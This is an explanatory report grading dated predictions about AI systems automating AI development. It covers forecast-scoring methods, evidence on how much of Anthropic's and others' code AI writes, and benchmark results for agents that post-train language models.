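# How well short-horizon predictions about automating AI development have held up

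## What counts as automating AI development, and how is a prediction about it scored?

Automating AI development means having AI systems do the work of building AI systems: writing the code that trains a model, preparing its data, running experiments, and eventually deciding what to try next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models openly pursue this. Since about 2022, their leaders, independent researchers and commentators have made dated predictions about it. Many are short-horizon predictions, which fall due within about three years or serve as early checkpoints of a longer forecast. By December 2026, enough of these short-horizon predictions have come due to check.

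People are interested in such dates because AI may become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect effects that could be good or bad. Faster research would bring forward both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, and fewer people would understand in detail how the systems were developed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability.

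### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The resulting "base model" is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions.

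Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant, or into an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also train it on human feedback, such as ratings of its answers, and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass tests. During and after post-training, they test the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that yield a score) and deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. After release, engineers keep the model running for its users.

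In practice the stages blur. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, are probably different continuations of one base model. (The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of AI progress.)

Research scientists propose changes to this process, and research engineers turn them into code. Infrastructure engineers maintain the chips, contractors write and rate example answers, and safety staff and outside testers probe the result. Most ideas never reach the big training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what worked into a core run. Failure at any step can delay the rest. OpenAI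 counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so a statistic about its median researcher covers more than scientists.

### Six phases of research work

Since the same chores recur at every stage of training, a list of stages is a poor guide to what AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work by activity instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, modelled the list on a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its own list has more than sixty tasks in six phases:

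- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and chips.
- Design: research ideas and the engineering specifications for testing them.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware under them, and the service to users.
- Analyze: experimental results, the behaviour of models before and after release, and other groups' work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

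Each task also gets a rating from 0 to 5. A 0 means that AI adds nothing, a 2 that it speeds up parts of a task a human still drives, and a 3 that it does large chunks under close direction. A 4 means that AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and a 5 that it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and concedes that a list drawn from human workflows could miss the automation entirely if AI systems did research in some other way.

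The word "automate" is ambiguous because a system could handle some phases and not others. It could write nearly all the code (Build) and monitor the training runs (Run) while people still chose every project (Decide). OpenAI's data roughly fits this description. When the company sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's list, research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Tests of AI ability have a similar skew, and Chan and colleagues point out that most cover software engineering while few cover choosing ideas.

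How much that gap matters depends on how researchers spend their time. In earlier interviews, AI researchers told Epoch AI that coming up with hypotheses is quick and implementing them takes much longer, though they considered both crucial. Automating implementation would therefore save a great deal of labour, but researchers would still have to decide what is worth implementing.

### Four claims that sound alike

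Much of the confusion about automating AI development comes from treating four claims as one: that AI does a share of the work, that it can do a task alone, that it speeds up development overall, and that it replaces the people who do it.

The share of work done by AI is the easiest measure to count. According to Anthropic figures reported by Fortune (2026), the company's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. These figures measure output, not how closely people directed the work or whether all the extra code was worth having.

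Doing a task alone is a matter of ability, which is usually tested by giving a system a task, leaving it to work without help, and checking the result. Systems can be much more capable in tests than their use at work would suggest because, as Chan and colleagues observe, research has vaguer objectives and messier feedback than a benchmark. A system described as "automated" may also still rely on people. OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean a system that people direct and that handles clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. In the company's own usage data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

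Whether AI speeds up the whole depends on the parts it leaves alone. Forecasters call the speed-up factor "uplift", so an uplift of 2x means that work goes twice as fast. Suppose a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on coding and AI makes coding *s* times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes half the total time and becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8x. Even instantaneous coding would give only a 2x speedup. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports an example at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports, from a single company document, that Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged production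 code in August 2026. Anthropic considered its research significantly faster as a result, but did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast.

Replacement is about jobs, but figures about work can be misread as figures about workers. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a viral post's claim about 80% of the engineers to a figure about 80% of the code. OpenAI's statement that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday could be misread in the same way. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that the figure measures work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Some forecasts are about whether AI could replace workers, whether or not anyone is laid off. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone is reached when the leading company would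 rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which could happen while the company keeps every engineer.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, including tests that compare AI alone with humans and with mixed teams (ability), software that tracks how researchers spend their hours (share of work), the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance (speed of the whole), and the number of researchers (replacement). They advise combining several measures because none tracks automation perfectly.

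### Verdicts and scores

Suppose that on 1 January 2025 the best AI agent solves 40% of the tasks in a named coding test. A forecaster gives a 70% chance that some agent will solve at least 80% by 31 December 2025, and expects a steady climb from 40% to 80%. Here is how the forecast would fare under different outcomes, judged in December 2026.

| What happens | Verdict | Brier score | Log score (bits) | Pace ratio |
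|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches 80% on the last day of 2025 | Met on time | 0.09 | −0.51 | 1.0 |
| The best agent stands at 70% at the deadline and reaches 80% in April 2026 | Met late | 0.49 | −1.74 | 0.75 |
| The best agent stands at 50% at the deadline and is still below 80% in December 2026 | Missed | 0.49 | −1.74 | 0.25 |
| The test's owner withdraws it in mid-2025 and nobody publishes scores | Cannot be scored | none | none | none |
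| The forecast gave 31 December 2027 as its deadline | Not yet due | none | none | none so far |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

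The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so a 70% forecast scores log₂ 0.7 = −0.51 if the event occurs and log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better, and always forecasting 50% earns −1. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1, but a log score of −6.6. The log score has no lower limit, and for a forecast of 100% it would be minus infinity.

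Forecasters get their best expected Brier score or log score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes *p* and announces *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope in *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so it is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Either score's average means little without many forecasts, because even well-calibrated 70% forecasts fail three times in ten.

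As the table shows, the Brier and log scores do not distinguish a forecast that came true four months late from one that was far off. The pace ratio does, by dividing the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed. For example, a gain of 30 points where the forecast had 40 gives a ratio of 0.75. Readers easily mistake this for the fraction of the predicted level that was reached. At the deadline, the agent in the second row stood at 70 where the forecast had 80, which is 88% of the predicted level. On the AI blog Second Thoughts, a commenter writing as one of the graders of *AI 2027* had to clear up this confusion over a low figure for uplift, and added that most of the shortfall came from a revised estimate of how large uplift had originally been.

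The ratio also depends on the grader's choices. Where a quantity grows by doubling, it makes sense to count doublings. If a forecast has AI moving from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks (three doublings) and it reaches four hours (two), the pace ratio is 0.67, whereas in raw hours it would be 3/7, or 0.43. The result also depends on how the grader averages the predictions. The AI Futures Project's first grading of *AI 2027* put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when it averaged by category, while averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. That seems a fair reason, but an equally honest grader might have chosen 84% as the main result.

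### Why the scoring is hard

Many predictions lack resolution criteria, the stated test that decides whether a prediction came true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly exercise in collecting and grading such claims, Jessica Taylor marked this "False in the relevant sense", reasoning that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Someone who thinks Amodei meant lines would grade it differently. By contrast, the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, answered a survey in December 2024 with fixed questions about the end of 2025, so the answers could be scored directly a year later. They were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. The same forecaster suspected the opposite bias in earlier years but had registered no clear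 predictions to check.

In long-range forecasts, the choice of definition can change the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions matter in short-range forecasts too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its dates described what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had assumed the second, while its published materials implied the first. It has since settled on the second. A government-imposed slowdown would count against the older forecasts only if they are read as describing what would actually happen.

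Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot settle how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues agree that the companies hold the best data, such as internal productivity figures and commit logs, but worry that what reaches the public is largely self-reported by people with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. When a company predicts a date for its own product, the prediction is also partly a plan, because the company can redirect staff and chips to meet it.

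Forecasters often grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, never edits the original wording and publishes a justification with every verdict. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% on full hits alone and 57% with half credit for partial hits. For the 2025 batch, with two hits and five partial hits out of ten, giving half credit raises the result from 20% to 45%. The AI Futures Project changed its method between gradings. Its August 2026 estimate of 70% to 90% of the predicted pace leaves out older items, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and the first grading had found benchmark progress surprisingly slow. There is a case for dropping old checkpoints because they are weak evidence about the current pace, but the change means that the two headline figures are not comparable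 and the rise between them does not show acceleration.

Careful grading can't remove selection bias. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but cautioned that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive near-term results. Taylor also calls the collection a convenience sample and prefers specific claims with close deadlines because they can be checked. Both choices are reasonable, but they bias the record, which also omits people who expected an ordinary year and never said so publicly. The State of AI Report has a related problem because it deliberately picks unusual events. It notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be worthless. The hit rate from any such collection is therefore a poor estimate of how well the field as a whole foresaw events. It is an even worse guide to vague, long-range claims, since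 Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-range, well-specified questions may not carry over.

### Rules for doubtful cases

Each prediction is scored on its original wording and publication date. A later restatement counts as a new prediction with its own deadline. When a forecaster gives a range, the deadline is the later end, so "three to six months" means six months. "By 2026" without further detail means by the end of 2026. A prediction that something will not happen is scored "met on time" if it has not happened by the deadline.

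We interpret an ambiguous claim as a careful listener would have understood it in its original setting. If two readings meet that standard and lead to different verdicts, we report both verdicts and the reading behind each. We mark a prediction "cannot be scored" only if no fair reading yields a test that the available evidence can decide. We give no partial credit. A prediction that came close is still scored as late or missed, and we describe the size of the gap in words or as a pace ratio.

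Evidence has to measure what the forecast was about. The share of code written by AI cannot confirm a forecast about overall speed, and a benchmark result cannot confirm one about jobs. This report accepts companies' own figures, and names the company, because often there are no others. Where a forecaster gave a probability, the verdict records only whether the event happened, and the forecaster is judged by a Brier or log score, since someone who gave an event a 30% chance was not wrong merely because it didn't happen. Verdicts of "missed" are as of early December 2026, and some may later change to "met late".

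## Did AI write most of the code by the dates predicted?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the most disputed short-horizon predictions about AI. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought "we'll be there in three to six months", where "there" was a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He was more tentative about the longer term, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" with AI "writing essentially all of the code".

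He did not predict that programmers would be out of work by then. He thought someone would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. As long as people were needed for those tasks, he expected programmers to become more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date.

Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, placed Amodei's remark in the week of 13 March and reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disputed it that Tuesday, so Amodei must have spoken on about 10 March. His deadlines were about 10 September 2025 for AI to write 90% of code and about 10 March 2026 for it to write essentially all of it.

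### All code, or Anthropic's code?

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Most people took the forecast to cover all code produced, as Fore did and as in a September 2025 column in The Information. This is the more natural reading, since Froman had asked about jobs across the economy. Amodei's phrasing ("what we are finding") gives some support to a narrower reading, that he meant code at Anthropic, and he later defended the forecast in roughly those terms. Both readings are fair, and they lead to different verdicts on the forecast.

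If Amodei meant all code, his forecast was far off at its deadline. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, ITPro looked for evidence just after the six months had passed and found nothing close to 90%. In November 2024, Google put the share of its code written by AI at more than 25%. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated the share at 20% to 30% for some of Microsoft's code.

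Those numbers look much closer to Krishna's forecast that AI could write 20% to 30% of code, not 90%. His forecast was right as a reply to Amodei's six-month timetable, so its verdict is "met on time", but it can't be scored as a lasting limit because it has no deadline.

There is little data on how much code AI was writing outside the AI companies in 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) described a study in the journal *Science* of Python functions on GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code. The researchers estimated that AI had written about 29% of the functions in the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. The study covers only Python, and the code it examined must predate the article.

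GitHub commit counts suggest a much higher share. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, but 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. The number of programmers cannot have grown fourteenfold. If people still made a billion commits a year, machines would be making 13 of every 14, or 93%. This estimate is too rough to support a verdict, because agents may save their work in many small steps, ordinary scripts make commits too, and a commit can contain one line or ten thousand. Still, AI is closer to writing 90% of all code than it was in September 2025. The verdict on this reading is "missed", though better data could change it to "met late".

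### The record at Anthropic

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers accept into the shared codebase. Amodei made his forecast a month after the release.

When the six months ran out, Amodei spoke as if his prediction had come true. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought the forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

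Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines across the company, and around 90% only on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included useful code that was never merged, such as single-use scripts, but Greenblatt doubted that most listeners would have understood the forecast to include such code. He also urged Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more official and explain how it was measured.

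Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code it merged to production in May 2026. Its first official figure above 90% came in October 2026, in the prospectus for its public share offering. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September.

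| Period | Claude's or AI's share at Anthropic | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines (outside estimate) | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Code company-wide | Fortune |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", with no definition | Montoro |

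September 2026 is thus the earliest well-documented month at or above 90%. On the Anthropic reading, the prediction was met a year late. Reaching 90% took eighteen months instead of the six Amodei had allowed, a pace ratio of 0.33. Growth was faster at first. If the starting share was 3%, Anthropic's share rose 47 points in the first seven months, or 0.46 of the predicted pace.

The delay may have been shorter than a year. Anthropic calls its May figure conservative because its method fails to credit Claude with some lines, and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no person wrote. As a rough check, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still typed as much by hand as they had in 2024, their own lines would make up one-eighth of the total, or 12.5%. If they typed half as much, the figure would be about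 6%. Anthropic could therefore have passed 90% by May, about eight months late. One could argue that the forecast came true on time, or nearly so, only by counting throwaway scripts.

Amodei's twelve-month forecast cannot be scored, because he said only that we "may" be in a world where AI writes "essentially all" of the code, which is compatible with either outcome, and he gave no probability. Anthropic had probably not reached "essentially all" by March 2026, and the wider world certainly hadn't. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code, but an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune a company-wide range of 70% to 90%. Four months later the figure for merged lines was still only "more than 80%". Greenblatt complained that people often misreport this part of the forecast, and a photo caption in Fore's article did so by changing "may" to "will".

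Greenblatt also thought that AI would write 90% of code, reasonably defined, 9 to 15 months after Amodei's original remark, between December 2025 and June 2026. Measured against September 2026, the prediction came true three months late, a pace ratio of 0.83. If Anthropic reached 90% in the spring, he was on time. His forecast was much more accurate than Amodei's, but it was also much easier to make, because he wrote seven months later and already knew that the share was around half.

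### What the miss cost

Amodei attached no probability to the 90% forecast, so any score depends on an interpretation. Redwood Research's reasonable interpretation is that a range of three to six months implies a median of about four and a half, which might mean a 65% chance of success within six months. The event did not happen by then, so Amodei's log score is log₂ 0.35, or −1.5 bits. A sceptic who gave the event a 15% chance would have scored log₂ 0.85, or −0.2 bits. The 15% is an assumption, because Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail but had not published a probability. The gap of 1.3 bits is consistent with Greenblatt's guess that he would have gained a little over 1 bit on Amodei. The Brier scores are 0.42 for Amodei and 0.02 for the sceptic.

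Amodei's loss depends on the probability we assign to his words. If "I think we'll be there" meant 90% confidence, he lost 3.3 bits. Even on the milder reading, he lost more than the 1 bit he would have lost by saying 50%. However, one miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei later claimed success and then partly withdrew the claim, and that many journalists reported only the claim of success. Anthropic has an incentive to make AI progress look fast and its own forecasts look right, and Greenblatt argued that people should not put much trust in its chief executive's offhand statistics. But he praised Amodei for making a prediction that others could check, and worried that criticism like his own would discourage executives from making more.

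### Zuckerberg's and Schmidt's predictions

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made two predictions about AI programmers in 2025. On an earnings call in January, Fore reports, he said he expected an AI agent to reach the coding and problem-solving abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" that year. The prediction was about ability, so an agent from any company would count.

There is no agreed test of whether AI matches a mid-level engineer, but such an engineer can usually take a goal and work out the method. Anthropic tracks something similar by using a Claude model to judge whether its coding agent completed real tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Many of the company's staff also thought that Claude's code was still worse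 than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. This evidence suggests the prediction was met about five months late, but that is a judgement call because nobody gave the same tasks to a group of mid-level engineers.

Zuckerberg made his second prediction in late April 2025. As quoted by Taylor, he guessed that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", and specified that he did not mean autocomplete. "These efforts" apparently meant Meta's work on AI, not its whole codebase. The deadline was the end of October 2026. The prediction cannot be scored, because that would take a count of the code behind Meta's AI work, and companies' figures for all their code are no substitute. It would be surprising if the prediction had failed, since AI's share of the code at Anthropic went from almost nothing to about half in some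 eight months, and Meta had eighteen.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a more ambitious prediction. In 2025 he thought it likely that world-class AI programmers would appear "within the next one or two years". If he meant AI that writes world-class code, the prediction may already have come true. Anthropic considers its engineers among the best in the world at building AI systems, so if Claude's code is now about as good as theirs, it is world-class. But a world-class programmer also knows what is worth building, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals. If Schmidt meant the whole job, the prediction is not due until 2027.

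### Why the share of code is a weak measure

The answer depends partly on what counts as code. When Anthropic published its May 2026 figures, The Next Web reported in its headline that AI wrote 80% of the company's code, while The Decoder reported over 90%. Both numbers are based on the same document, but the lower one covers merged lines, and the higher one is an estimate from the company's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Google reported more than 25% in late 2024, when Anthropic's share was in the low single digits. The two companies were probably counting different things, since it seems unlikely that Google's engineers relied on AI so much more than the people who make Claude.

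AI companies also produce a lot of code that no employee would have written. A model in training may attempt a huge number of programming exercises, and companies also generate code as training data. Redwood Research excludes both, because counting them could raise AI's share without any change in how engineers work. Anthropic's prospectus does not resolve such questions about what to count. As Montoro points out, a "contribution" could be a line, a single change or a set of changes, and the company does not specify how much of Claude's code reaches users without human corrections.

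Even if counted perfectly, AI's share of the code would not measure how much useful work AI had added. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 60 by hand and have an AI write another 540, making the AI's share 90%. If each AI line is worth a tenth of one of hers, because most go into minor tools and quick charts, her total output is worth 60 + 54 = 114 of the old lines, a gain of 14%. If each is worth half of one of hers, the total is 330, more than three times her old output, but the AI's share is still 90%.

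Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies take responsibility for what they merge, so if 90% of merged code came from AI and productivity had not even doubled, quality must have collapsed. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than about four times.

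The objection is reasonable, but well-written code can still matter little. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. Some of this work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting lines of code doesn't distinguish those fixes from the code for a chart that somebody looked at once.

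Engineers' habits can also raise the share of AI-written code. Greenblatt suspected that some people at Anthropic used AI as much as possible to learn its strengths and test the company's own product, which would raise the share even on tasks that were just as quick to do by hand.

The measure also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Between May and September 2026, Anthropic's reported share rose only from over 80% to over 90%. Over roughly the same period, its figure for code per engineer rose from 8 to more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of that increase may come from a change in method, because the first figure is for a typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few very heavy users can raise. Anthropic considered even the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

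Nobody can carefully read 45 times as much code as before. The prospectus describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves, and Anthropic had already found that human review was slowing its work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website.

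Developers outside the AI companies could lose much of the time AI saved them to checking and fixing its code, at least in 2025. ITPro cites research by the cloud company Fastly in which the time spent fixing AI-generated code roughly cancelled out the time saved. In a large survey that year by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers said they did not trust the accuracy of AI's output.

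In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions. The company published an estimate that month that Claude "leads" a much smaller share of its AI research and development, 26%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

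## Can AI agents fine-tune models and run research projects alone, as predicted?

Years before chatbots became popular, Google hoped to automate parts of model building other than coding. In May 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML, software that designs neural networks. He hoped that in three to five years it would let hundreds of thousands of developers design networks for their own needs, which he said a few people with PhDs could do at the time. In 2018 Google launched a version for business customers, and Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, suggested that a hundred times as much computing power might replace machine-learning expertise.

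Pichai's deadline passed in May 2022, but the verdict is "cannot be scored" because he expressed a hope and nobody counted the developers. Dean's suggestion gets the same verdict because it had no date.

AutoML did work, within limits that people set. Engineers chose the building blocks, and the software combined them, trained the candidate networks and kept the ones that scored best. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on agents that train language models, describes a similar restriction in later systems for conventional machine learning, which take the data as given and adjust the input features, the type of model and its settings. Human researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the same year as Pichai's speech. Developers who wanted their own model increasingly fine-tuned a large pretrained one, so few of them needed a new design, and fine-tuning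 became more useful to automate than designing networks.

### What researchers expected

In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI about which parts of their work AI would take over. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to focus on coding, ranging from better assistance to autonomous agents. They disagreed substantially about when AI would do all of an AI researcher's tasks, according to Owen's summary of the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024).

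If "near-term" means within about three years, the coding forecast had until August 2027 to come true. It already has, so the verdict is "met on time". The half about coding assistants was a safe prediction because many programmers already used them in 2024, but the half about autonomous agents was riskier.

Most of Owen's interviewees also predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests that existed at the time would significantly accelerate AI research. Anthropic reports that its own research has sped up, which fits that prediction. But the prediction can't be scored, because it had no date and "significantly" could mean almost any speedup.

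In 2025, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, estimated that automating the job of research engineer would take three to seven years. That means between 2028 and 2032, so the forecast is not yet due. In a later essay, "Lossy self-improvement", Lambert wrote that AI tools were already "abruptly transforming" engineering and research jobs.

The researchers Owen interviewed wanted harder, more open-ended tests of AI's research ability. In 2026 two groups published such tests, one for fine-tuning and one for whole research projects.

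### Ten hours to fine-tune a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents can do post-training without human help. In each run, an agent is given one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) to train for one of seven tests, which cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The agent has ten hours, internet access and one H100 (a powerful Nvidia AI chip). It gets no starter code, training data or suggested method, so it has to find or make the data and write and run the training program itself. The researchers then score the trained model on the test. The agent may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation program or fine-tune any model except the one supplied.

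In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent first tested the model on 20 sample problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for programming examples, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training attempt, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, supplied a file whose absence had blocked the evaluation, and got a score of 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude fees.

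To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues compare each agent's models with the official versions that the models' own developers post-trained. Each test has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score − untrained score).

A point therefore counts for more on tests where official post-training raised the score only a little. A point on the graduate science test, where the gap is about 28 points, has three times the weight of a point on function calling, where the gap is about 84. Closing the whole gap on any test adds the same amount to the total, so an agent's overall progress from the untrained score to the official one is the average share of the gap it closes across the seven tests.

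| What did the post-training | Overall score | Share of the gap closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained base models) | 7.5% | 0% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% | 6% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% | 22% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% | *TrainExplorer* |
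| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (released July 2026) | 36.2% | 66% | *TrainExplorer* |
| *TrainExplorer*'s own system, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% | *TrainExplorer* |
| The models' developers | 51.1% | 100% | Rank and colleagues |

The best score on *PostTrainBench* rose from 23.2% in the March 2026 paper to 27.9% in the version for that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%. That model dates from July, so the table may understate what the newest models can do. The best score rose by about 26 points in the ten months from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, agents would match the official models around January 2027.

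The pace may not last, because the early points were easy to get. Base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. Putting worked examples in the prompt raises their score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues predicted in March that agents would reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They were right, though they gave no date. They expected that approaching 50% would be harder and would probably take methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or learning from a stronger model.

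The scores on individual tests support this. GPT-5.6 Sol's models average 94% on function calling, compared with 85% for the official models. But they score 7.5% on competition mathematics, where the official models score 29%, and 26% on creative writing, where the official models score 70%.

Agents had already beaten some official models in the original study. One raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent had an advantage because it had to improve only one score, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things. But the agents had only ten chip-hours, and official post-training can take thousands. *PostTrainBench* doesn't include a fairer comparison, in which human engineers would get the same ten hours and the same single test.

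### Sticking with the first idea

Every agent in the original study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, and only after supervised fine-tuning. Agents often wrote several versions of a training program, but they mostly changed the data or the settings. Many stopped well before the ten-hour limit. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes a similar finding by Lim and colleagues, whose agents could repair their code and keep retraining but rarely revised their original strategy when the results were poor.

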